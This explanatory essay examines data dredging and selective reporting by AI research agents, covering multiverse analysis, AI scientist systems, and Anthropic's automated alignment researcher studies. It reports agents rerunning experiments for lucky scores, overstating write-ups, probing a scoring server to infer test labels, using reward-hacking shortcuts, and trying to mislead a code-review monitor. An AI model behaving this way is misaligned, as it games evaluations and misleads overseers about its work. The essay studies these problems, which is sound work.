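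Averaging can't explain everything, because the average of all the models in Miao and colleagues' later rounds had already shifted before any agent made its choice. The ten compulsory rounds are a likely reason, because they gave each agent nine chances to react to disappointing results. The agents in the other study wrote a research design first and didn't have to produce a set number of models. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the pro-immigration agents came to favour data on new arrivals over the total number of immigrants, as pro-immigration researchers do. Alizadeh and colleagues looked for the same habits in their agents and found none. The language models also differed, though Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps with Codex. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

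Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that told agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Codex hardly changed. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed either, but the number of its runs supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 out of 20 to 18, which a check of the estimates alone would have missed.

The paper attributes the change mainly to Claude Code leaving out rules for reaching a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be significant, but its counts suggest this explains only a small part. The number of plans without such a rule rose from 9 to 12. Among plans with a rule, support for the hypothesis rose from none of 11 to at least six of eight. The agent mostly followed the instruction to select, whether or not it had written a rule.

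### One run and many runs

An agent that gets a specific question and a neutral prompt may not dredge in a single run, but a user can still dredge by running it many times and keeping only the results they want. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code declined to support the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs with a neutral prompt. A user who wanted support could have kept one of the other two runs and deleted the rest. If each run has a 10% chance of supporting the hypothesis, the chance that at least one does is 65% in ten runs and 88% in 20. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 20 runs would cost about $34.

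In this situation the user does the dredging. The agent that wrote the report the user kept may have worked honestly. Its log would show nothing wrong, because the other 19 runs are in separate logs. An audit of single sessions, like Meta's, would not detect the dredging either. Gunsilius and colleagues' correction applies to the agent's choices and explicitly excludes the user's. Someone has to count the runs as well as the analyses within each run.

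The same distinction explains much of the apparent disagreement between the studies. Agents' findings shifted little when they tested a stated claim and the researchers averaged the results, but shifted a lot when the task required them to pick one result from many, whether the prompt asked for a compelling finding, the most supportive specification, or the best of 100 models. Miao and colleagues' study is the most worrying because its agents received no instruction about which result to prefer.

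### Multiverse analysis

One remedy is a multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the defensible choices at each step, run every combination and report all the results instead of picking among them. A specification curve is a chart that sorts these results by size and marks the choices behind each one.

Suppose a school wants to know whether a reading programme raised test scores. Researchers could use a reading test or a vocabulary test, include or exclude pupils who were often absent, and adjust for last year's scores or not. These three choices give eight possible analyses. The table gives invented estimates of the gain in points, with p-values in brackets.

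| Test and pupils | No adjustment | Adjusted for last year's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, all pupils | 1.6 (0.11) | 0.8 (0.32) |
| Reading, without frequent absentees | 2.2 (0.046) | 1.1 (0.22) |
| Vocabulary, all pupils | 0.9 (0.37) | 0.2 (0.80) |
| Vocabulary, without frequent absentees | 1.5 (0.17) | 0.4 (0.66) |

Someone who dredged would report a gain of 2.2 points with a p-value of 0.046. In the full table, the median gain is 1.0 points and only one result is significant. Adjusting for last year's scores matters more than any other choice. It cuts the average gain from about 1.6 points to 0.6, so the pupils in the programme were probably ahead before it began. This is a reason to trust the right-hand column more, and a simple average of the eight results would hide it.

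All eight estimates are positive, but they come from largely the same pupils, so this is much weaker evidence than eight separate studies would give. If the school had assigned pupils at random, a permutation test would give a single p-value for the whole table by repeatedly shuffling who took part and recalculating the median of the eight estimates.

Agents make it practical to run thousands of analyses of the same question. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that passed AI review, for about $100. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses could find a significant effect in either direction. The range of estimates was about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval, so a typical paper on this question would greatly understate the uncertainty.

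They also propose an *m-value* to show how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as high) and (share with a result at least as low)

In the school example, the estimate of 2.2 is the highest of eight, so its m-value is 2 × 1/8, or 0.25. For the immigration question, 40% of the human teams' significant results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people and agents prefer different methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried, and an unusual analysis may even be the best one.

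A post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (Jessica, 2026), raises a more basic objection. Jessica had Claude Code run a multiverse analysis of one of her own papers, and it summarised the results by counting how many were significant. She argues that this count has no clear meaning, because the analyses are not a random sample of anything. In the school example, adding ten slightly different definitions of "often absent" would change the share of significant results without adding any information about the programme. The m-value has the same weakness, since it depends on which analyses the agents happened to produce, and agents can produce the same analysis more than once. In Alizadeh and colleagues' data, 35% of Claude Code's models had an exact duplicate, and one model appeared 18 times.

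A multiverse is therefore better for showing what a result depends on than for estimating the probability that it is true. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* used one to check a human team's analysis of the red-card data. Agents received the team's written method and filled in whatever it left unstated. Their estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the unstated choices had not produced the result. The check did not cover the choices the team had written down, which other teams with the same data had made differently.

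## AI systems that run experiments and write the paper

Systems known as AI scientists choose the benchmark, invent the method, run the experiments and write the paper, so they have more chances to select a flattering result than an agent that analyses survey data somebody else collected. In 2025, the developers of one such system, The AI Scientist v2, submitted three of its papers for blind review at a machine-learning workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that a developer could submit many generated papers, report the acceptances and never disclose the failures, which would be a form of data dredging that uses peer review as the test.

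*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines how two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, decide what to report. The researchers invented a task so that neither system could recall the answers from training. The task is to accept or reject rows of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". Because the researchers made the data, they knew how hard each version of the task was and how well a legitimate method could do.

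### Choosing the benchmark and the metric

Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and asked it to pick four for its evaluation. They gave the datasets random five-letter names and shuffled the list in every run. The only clue to difficulty was a "best previous score" for each dataset, which they set higher for easier ones. In a second set of runs, they left these scores out.

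Agent Laboratory did not choose datasets by difficulty. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, and leaving out the scores barely changed this. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when it saw no scores, but seeing them raised the share of its choices from the easiest fifth from 18% to 47%. A high score on an easy benchmark can mislead readers, even though this isn't dredging, because the system chose before it had any results of its own.

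To test for misuse of metrics, the researchers used two equally reasonable versions of accuracy that could be made to disagree. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. The researchers then mislabelled 30% of the most varied rows in the test set, choosing rows with varied shapes in some runs and varied colours in others. When the mislabelled rows were those with varied colours, a simple classifier scored 66.6% on the shape-weighted measure and 61.6% on the colour-weighted one. A system that cherry-picks would report the higher score.

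Neither system did this consistently. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where it had the lower score. When they listed the colour metric first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape metric, which had the higher score. This is consistent with cherry-picking, but three runs are weak evidence. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both metrics, but in 16 of its 40 runs it reported neither and used something else, such as a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues call these choices arbitrary rather than deliberate. Arbitrary choices don't favour good results by themselves, but they give a later selection step more results to choose from.

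### Perfect scores on wrong labels

The test for data leakage also used wrong labels. If 20% of the test labels are flipped at random, a method that has learned the rule perfectly will score 80%. It can score much higher only if it has had access to the test labels. Luo and colleagues ran each system 20 times with 20% or 30% of the labels flipped.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71% where the ceiling was 70%. Its code used only part of the benchmark. On a subset of 1,000 items, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, so a method could easily score 71% by luck without looking at the test labels. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five runs, scoring 100% in three of them. Neither system had looked at the test labels. The AI Scientist v2 had used a subset of the data or generated a new dataset, and an easy dataset without wrong labels has no ceiling at 80%.

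Whether this counts as fabricating data depends on the definition of fabrication. The scores came from experiments that the systems had run, but some of the papers presented results from a subset of the data or an invented dataset without saying so. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was to speed up training or prototyping. Luo and colleagues attribute the same behaviour in The AI Scientist v2 to feedback that favours quick routes to a high score. They found no evidence that either system intended to deceive, but a reader would be wrong about which data the method had been tested on.

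### Letting the test score pick the winner

The fourth experiment concerns dredging proper. Both systems try several versions of a project and use a language model to choose the best. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether test scores influenced that choice. They proceeded as follows:

1. Collect five versions of a project, ranked in the same order by their training, validation and test scores.
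2. Ask the system to choose the best.
3. Reverse the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation scores has the worst test score, and change nothing else.
4. Ask again.

A system that ignores test scores would choose the same version both times. The table gives its choices in 200 trials of each kind.

| System and version chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
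|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% |

The 200 trials came from only 20 projects, so they are not all independent, but the shift is far too large to dismiss, especially for The AI Scientist v2. Choosing by test score can be reasonable, because a model that does well in training and badly on the test deserves suspicion. The mistake is to report the same test score in the paper as if it had played no part in the choice.

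The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates the reported score, which depends on the size of the test set. If five versions are equally good and each gets about 80% right, the best of the five should score about half a point too high on the 10,000 test items used here, and about two points too high on 500 items. Trying hundreds of versions would inflate the score more.

These systems date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they ran on. Taking the first four items on a list looks like a weakness that a better model might not have. Selection by test score is less likely to disappear on its own, because the pipeline shows test results to the component that makes the choice. A developer can prevent it by withholding those results until the end.

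### Reading the paper or reading the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could catch these four problems. For each problem, they assembled 200 projects, half with the problem and half without, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each project. The model saw only the finished paper in one condition, and the paper, logs and code in the other.

| Problem | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
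|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Overall, the reviewer was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The last row, selection by test score, is the most informative because the researchers did not need to plant those cases. They had to plant most of the leakage by hand, changing the code and logs to match, and if the paper stayed as it was, a reviewer who saw only the paper had little to find. With logs and code, the reviewer caught twice as many cases of selection by test score and raised almost no more false alarms.

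That is good evidence for requiring logs, but 74% is not enough for automatic rejection. If one paper in ten had a given problem, the reviewer with full access would correctly flag about eight of every 100 papers and wrongly flag 27. A newer model would probably do better, and a person can check 35 flagged papers more easily than 100.

Other studies reach similar conclusions. MechEvalAgent, the checker for interpretability studies, agreed with human experts far less often when it couldn't run code. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool for reviewing papers, can't be trusted on its own. *Into the Unknown* (2026) warns that a paper can seem sound even when nobody ran its experiments as described.

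### How much of a result belongs to the idea

Even with complete logs, it would be unclear whether a good score is evidence for the idea being tested or only for the program used to test it. An AI scientist tests an idea by writing a program, and another program for the same idea might score differently. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *The Implementation Lottery*. They wrote down ideas for improving a standard classifier on tables of data, such as filtering out weak variables or rescaling the variables so that they are uncorrelated. Language models then independently wrote many programs for each idea. The study covers 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks.

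In the main experiment, programs that faithfully carried out the same idea typically differed by about one percentage point of accuracy, which is as large as many published improvements. Some of this difference is measurement noise. In one typical case, twelve programs scored between 86.25% and 87.5% on a test of only 160 items, so the best and the worst differed by two right answers. But some of it is real, because programs that did better on one part of the data also tended to do better on another (correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7).

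Ning and colleagues then imitated a research agent. On one part of the data, they chose the idea whose five programs had the best average score and saved the best of those programs. On another part, they compared the saved program with twelve new programs for the same idea. They did this with two ways of writing code, one limited to four model calls and one that let an agent work more freely.

| Average gain over the baseline, in points | Limited calls | Free agent |
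|---|---|---|
| Saved program | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.38 | 0.45 |

So most of the gain from limited calls, and over half of the free agent's gain, came from the particular program, not the idea. The confidence intervals for the differences are wide (0.08 to 0.82 and 0.05 to 1.12). The difference was only about 0.03 points on the typical task, and a few tasks account for most of the average. New programs that crashed also count as large losses. When Ning and colleagues looked only at faithful programs that ran, the free agent's difference was 0.33, and leaving out one task reduced it to 0.01.

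A single successful run therefore shows that one program works. That is enough for someone who plans to reuse the program, but it is much weaker evidence for someone who plans to build on the idea. Rerunning the same program with new random seeds added little information in this study, because roughly 70 to 80% of programs got the same score on all three seeds. Writing a second program was more informative. Neural networks usually vary more from seed to seed, so rerunning them with new seeds may be more useful.

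### Mistaking the luckiest program for the best idea

Suppose an agent has two ideas, A and B, and writes five programs for each. The table shows hypothetical accuracy gains, in points.

| Idea | Five programs | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | −0.8, 0.0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

An agent that keeps only the highest score will report that B is the better idea, with a gain of 1.8 points. Another team that reads the paper and writes its own program for B should expect a gain of 0.5 points, half of what it could expect from A.

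More searching makes this error more likely. For independent programs whose scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is

expected best = average + spread × c

where the spread is the standard deviation and c grows with the number of programs, from 0 for one program to about 1.16 for five and 1.87 for 20. The bonus for luck is therefore largest for the idea with the most erratic programs. If A's programs vary by 0.2 points and B's by 1 point, the chance of wrongly preferring B is as follows.

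| Programs per idea | Choosing by best score | Choosing by average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 73% | 14% |
| 20 | 98% | 1% |

An agent that tries 20 programs per idea and keeps the highest score would do worse here than an agent that tries just one program per idea.

B's best program may still be worth keeping. If about 60% of a program's advantage carries over to new data, B's best should gain about 1.3 points there, slightly more than A's best. The agent could justify saving the code on that basis, but not recommending the idea.

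I made the ideas differ sharply in spread to show the effect.

 

Ning and colleagues found no clear difference in their own data between choosing an idea by its best program out of three and choosing it by the average of three. Their intervals are consistent with a difference of about half a point in either direction. Choosing by the best program is most risky when some ideas give much more variable results than others.

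### Newer models against a human method

Epoch AI's evaluation shows how more recent agents behave when they are trying to raise a score. Owen and Bye had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol try to invent a training technique, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong baseline to beat. They measured the results against self-distillation policy optimization, a published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

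On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the published method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded the parts that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, that may understate what the model could do, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

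Both models reported scores that they had inflated by dredging, using near-identical reruns. They also overstated their work in the text, describing their mechanisms in detail although those mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledging earlier work that their own reasoning showed they had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue.

A complete list of runs would expose the reruns but not the borrowed ideas. To catch the borrowed ideas, a reviewer has to know the literature and check whether the score falls when the supposed innovation is removed. Fable 5.1, a later model, claimed as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. That claim is overstated even if the model ran the experiment only once.

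The evaluation covers one task and one human method, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI research in general. However, the newer models scored below the original result even though they had probably seen the published paper, which contains the answer, in training. Fable 5 also scored below it when given the paper's full text.

### Two questions with unpublished answers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on questions without a score to maximise. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed Claude's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

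One question was how to use signals from inside a model for tabular data to detect when it becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that such signals offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap".

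The agent took a few failures as proof that nothing of the kind could work, which is overstatement without dredging for success. It is also the implementation lottery in reverse, where an unlucky implementation makes a useful idea look useless. In the example above, a single program for idea B has a 31% chance of showing no gain, so an agent that drops an idea after one weak experiment will often discard a useful one.

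The other question was whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits. David Africa, the reviewer, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The agent had apparently hand-picked five traits, and its results did not extend to ten. It also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait partly by counting words typical of it, which could make the agent's control over the trait look stronger than it was.

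The researchers who read the logs found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. Subagents invented or misrepresented results in five cases, but the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught all five. This finding doesn't rule out data dredging, because an agent can disclose every experiment and still choose its traits and measures based on earlier results, which is the problem Gelman and Loken described.

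Review of the paper alone worked better here than in Luo and colleagues' test. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The weaknesses were visible in the text, whereas selection by test score usually isn't. But both papers were bad, so the result doesn't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of their reviewers, and cited its approval of early drafts in their final reports.

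The researchers repeated the first question with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had left its reruns out of its write-up for Owen and Bye. This time it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The difference may come from the tasks, since one was to get a higher score and the other was to write a paper, which could report a failure. Each task was run only once, so the difference could also be chance.

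Two questions are a small sample, and Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. The researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released the reviews and, for the question whose original paper is now public, the detailed logs, so that others can check their reading. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, their shorter account, reports that they spent over a hundred hours analysing logs, which few journals could ask of a reviewer.

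## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In two other studies, Anthropic gave Claude agents a safety problem, a score that measured success, and freedom to try as many methods as time allowed. Claude Opus 4.8 had no such score when it wrote its two rejected papers. Anthropic calls the agents in these studies automated alignment researchers (AARs). In the April 2026 study, the agents looked for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. In the August 2026 study, they tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The August methods carried over more reliably to tests the agents had not seen, but the August tests were also easier to pass.

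### Learning from a weaker teacher

If future models know more than the people who train them, some of the feedback those people give will be wrong. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with a weak model in place of the human. The weak model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, labels a set of examples and makes many mistakes. A strong model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learns from those labels. The goal is for the strong model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

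The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it were trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is only as accurate as the weak model, and a negative PGR means it is less accurate.

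Wen and colleagues built three yes-or-no tasks: judging which of two chatbot replies is better, whether an answer to a maths problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. They used one part of each task's data to train the weak model and another to train the strong one. They used a third part to test the strong model on similar examples, and the last to test it on examples of a different kind. These came from other collections of replies for chat and from a well-known competition for maths, and were harder problems for coding.

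Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, or 800 hours of agent time in total. Each had its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start, and they shared results and code. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, and their work cost about $18,000.

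This comparison shows that the agents beat well-tuned published methods. It is weaker evidence of what two researchers could have done with the same freedom, because the agents could invent methods, started with the researchers' code, and had far more working time. The agents also benefited from starting suggestions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score.

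### A test set that answers every submission

The agents never had the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a server any number of times and get back a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues concede that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

This is adaptive reuse. Each time an agent keeps a version because it scored higher, the method may fit these particular test examples more closely, even though the agent has never seen a test label. The PGR of 0.97 came from this search, so measuring how much of it is real requires data that the search did not use.

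In the clearest case of dredging, the agents deliberately exploited random seeds, the numbers that determine chance aspects of training such as the order of the examples. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many different seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used that model to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Gains due to luck could partly carry over from one generation to the next and accumulate.

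Using many seeds can be a sound part of a method. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trains 16 models with different seeds and combines their predictions. Anyone who repeats this procedure gets the benefit of all 16 models without needing to know which one did best on the test. If an agent instead reports only the best of 16, a new set of seeds will probably not match its result.

PGR magnifies this kind of luck because it divides by the gap between the two models. In the example above, with 1,000 test items, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, or about 0.07 in PGR. The best of 100 equally good, independent models would then have a measured PGR about 0.17 too high.

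This arithmetic also helps explain what happened when the researchers limited submissions. A limit suppressed the tricks only if it was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks. In the example, cutting submissions from 1,000 to 100 would lower the expected bonus for luck only from 0.22 to 0.17, and even ten submissions would leave a bonus of about 0.11.

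Some agents used the server to steal labels. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the higher PGR showed which answer was correct. The agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure of. They would have guessed about half of those correctly anyway, so on 1,000 items this would add only two or three right answers, or a little over 0.01 in PGR. But about 1,000 submissions would reveal every label. A server that reported only clear improvements, as the Ladder does, would hide the effect of changing a single answer.

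### Shortcuts that also work on new data

Other tricks did not depend on luck. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. The programs in the coding task came from several language models, and an agent worked out which programs came from the same model and which of these groups contained more correct programs. Agents also wrote and ran tests to see which programs worked.

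These are cases of reward hacking, because the score was supposed to measure how well a strong model can learn from a weak one. They are also harder to detect than a lucky seed, because the most common answer to a maths problem tends to be right in a new set of problems too. Wen and colleagues report that methods based on such patterns also did well on a different kind of test data. Finding such a shortcut requires examining what the method does.

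The researchers had tried to remove such patterns. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that agents could not infer the answer from difficulty alone. None of them predicted the tricks the agents found, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the setup. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that relied on these hacks. Disqualification addresses the known cheating, but the winning score is still the highest of many on the same test data.

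The researchers used chat for the main search because it was the hardest of the three tasks to game. They reserved maths and coding to test whether the methods would carry over to other tasks.

### From chat to maths, coding and Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods that the agents had developed on chat and applied them to the other tasks. They could adjust the settings but not add or remove any part of the method. Anthropic gives the results:

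| Method | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat (0.97) | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

The best method's score on maths is strong evidence that its success on chat was not mainly luck, because a lucky fit to the chat examples would not help with maths. On coding, the method recovered only half as much of the gap as on maths, but still twice the human baseline. Adjusting the settings may have slightly inflated these scores through selection.

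Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the strong model's predictions before any training. Those predictions were much worse for code than for maths. The method therefore depended on the predictions being good enough, which happened to be true in two of the three tasks.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people find helpful. The method estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong, given the strong model's own predictions. It trains on the corrected labels, then updates the estimates and trains again. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

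The authors' explanation is similar to the one for coding. When they made the untrained model choose between two replies, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences badly, because they tried only a forced choice between A and B and did not let the model reason first. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents developed them on.

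Anthropic's summary describes the production-model trial as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, the method tested had a PGR of 0.78 on chat. The study therefore does not show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would perform on a production model. The one unsuccessful trial is also weak evidence against the 0.78 method, since a better way of drawing out the model's preferences might have worked.

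### Ten failures and several benchmarks for each

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a different kind of problem, which was to mitigate ten alignment failures (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection), and helping with harmful requests disguised by a trick (jailbreaks). For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

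Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any of the method's results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden steps, such as training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and submitted it for scoring.

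The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers measured how far the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps gets 40%, while an ordinary average would give it 57%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero. An agent therefore gains little by exploiting the quirks of a single benchmark.

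The number of attempts ranged from 44 for reward hacking to 221 for sycophancy. The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, and was 82% for deception.

Each of these figures is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases the result upward. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples each. If 150 equally good methods all truly raised accuracy on three such benchmarks from 50% to 75%, closing half of each gap, and their errors were independent, the best would appear to close about 59%. In practice the bias should be smaller, because every method is tested on the same examples. A bias of this size could account for a noticeable part of the 26% for sycophancy, but very little of the 96% for reward hacking.

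The agents still tried to pick lucky results. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent reran the same method hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent used training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the code reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. One lucky rerun reached the top three for its failure, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported method. The monitor was a Claude model that read the agents' work and reasoning, so the 2.4% includes only cheating it could detect.

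### Tests outside the search

For each failure, the researchers withheld one more benchmark, stored under a separate user account the agents could not read. The agents never received a score from it. On all ten failures, the method with the highest search score also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. If the methods had no effect there, this would happen about one time in 1,000.

Chen and colleagues then used the withheld benchmark themselves to select the best of the leading methods for each failure, and put the selected method through two further tests. They acknowledge that this made the withheld benchmark a validation set for those tests. With three candidates and 200 examples, the selection could inflate the withheld score by up to about 3 points.

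In one further test, they applied the chosen method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and it still beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark every time. The larger model often came from a different developer, so the methods were not tied to one model's quirks, but none of these models had more than 14 billion parameters.

The other test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns, trying to provoke the bad behaviour. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Of the evidence in the main experiments, this is the least affected by selection, because nobody had used Petri scores to choose these methods. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length, and the larger models gave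 similar results.

For two failures, the researchers audited methods from across the whole ranking, using 100 three-turn conversations per method. The table shows the Petri scores.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Around the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Reported winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

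On prompt injection, the winner closed 79% of the gap on the search benchmarks and about 86% of the distance to a perfect score in the Petri audit. On deception, it closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but only about 28% in the audit. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but the benchmark result for deception alone would suggest a much more honest model than the audit did.

The middle-ranked methods did about as well as the winners, whose Petri scores were 0.4 points better on prompt injection and no better on deception. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the same report, Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks past a certain point, that such small models may not be able to get much safer, or that the gains may continue too slowly to detect. Luck in the benchmark scores could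 also contribute, since it would raise methods to the top of the ranking without making the models safer. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to separate these explanations.

### The cost in other abilities

A method could make a model safer by making it less useful, so the researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. One version of the report says the accepted methods preserved general capability, and the other says they "largely" did.

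The more cautious wording is right. IFEval, the test of following instructions, had 200 prompts, and the check rejected a method only if its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues point out that each of these drops is within its own margin of error, and that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that ability is unchanged.

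The ten small drops are much stronger evidence together than any one is alone, so dismissing each separately would hide a likely effect. If the methods had no effect on this ability, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The true chance is higher because the tests shared prompts and some starting models, but the most likely explanation is still that the methods reduce this ability.

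The researchers saw the same pressure in two longer searches, where twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, the highest-scoring method closed 48% of the safety gap by the study's combined measure, partly by refusing harmless requests. The best method that passed all the checks closed 22%, and it only just passed the check for unnecessary refusals. A search that favours high scores will tend to select methods that barely pass the checks.

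### Why the August methods carried over

Several features of the August design could explain why its methods carried over more often.

| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents submitted | Predictions for the test examples | A trained model |
| What they optimised | PGR on one dataset | A combined score on three to five benchmarks |
| Review of the code before training | None described | Another copy of Claude |
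| Where the methods had to carry over | From chat to maths and coding | To another benchmark for the same failure |

Submitting a model prevents some of the April tricks because the server produces the predictions itself. An agent can't change one prediction at a time to work out a label, or run a test program and report the answer. Each attempt also needed half an hour of training, which limited how many the agents could submit.

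Chen and colleagues tested whether optimising several benchmarks helps agents find methods that carry over to new ones. They ran three teams of agents on jailbreaks, each optimising a single benchmark. Every team raised its score on that benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three held-out benchmarks, the average change was close to zero. In the main experiment, agents that optimised several sets of jailbreaks together had found a method that did carry over, which supports the idea that using several benchmarks helps.

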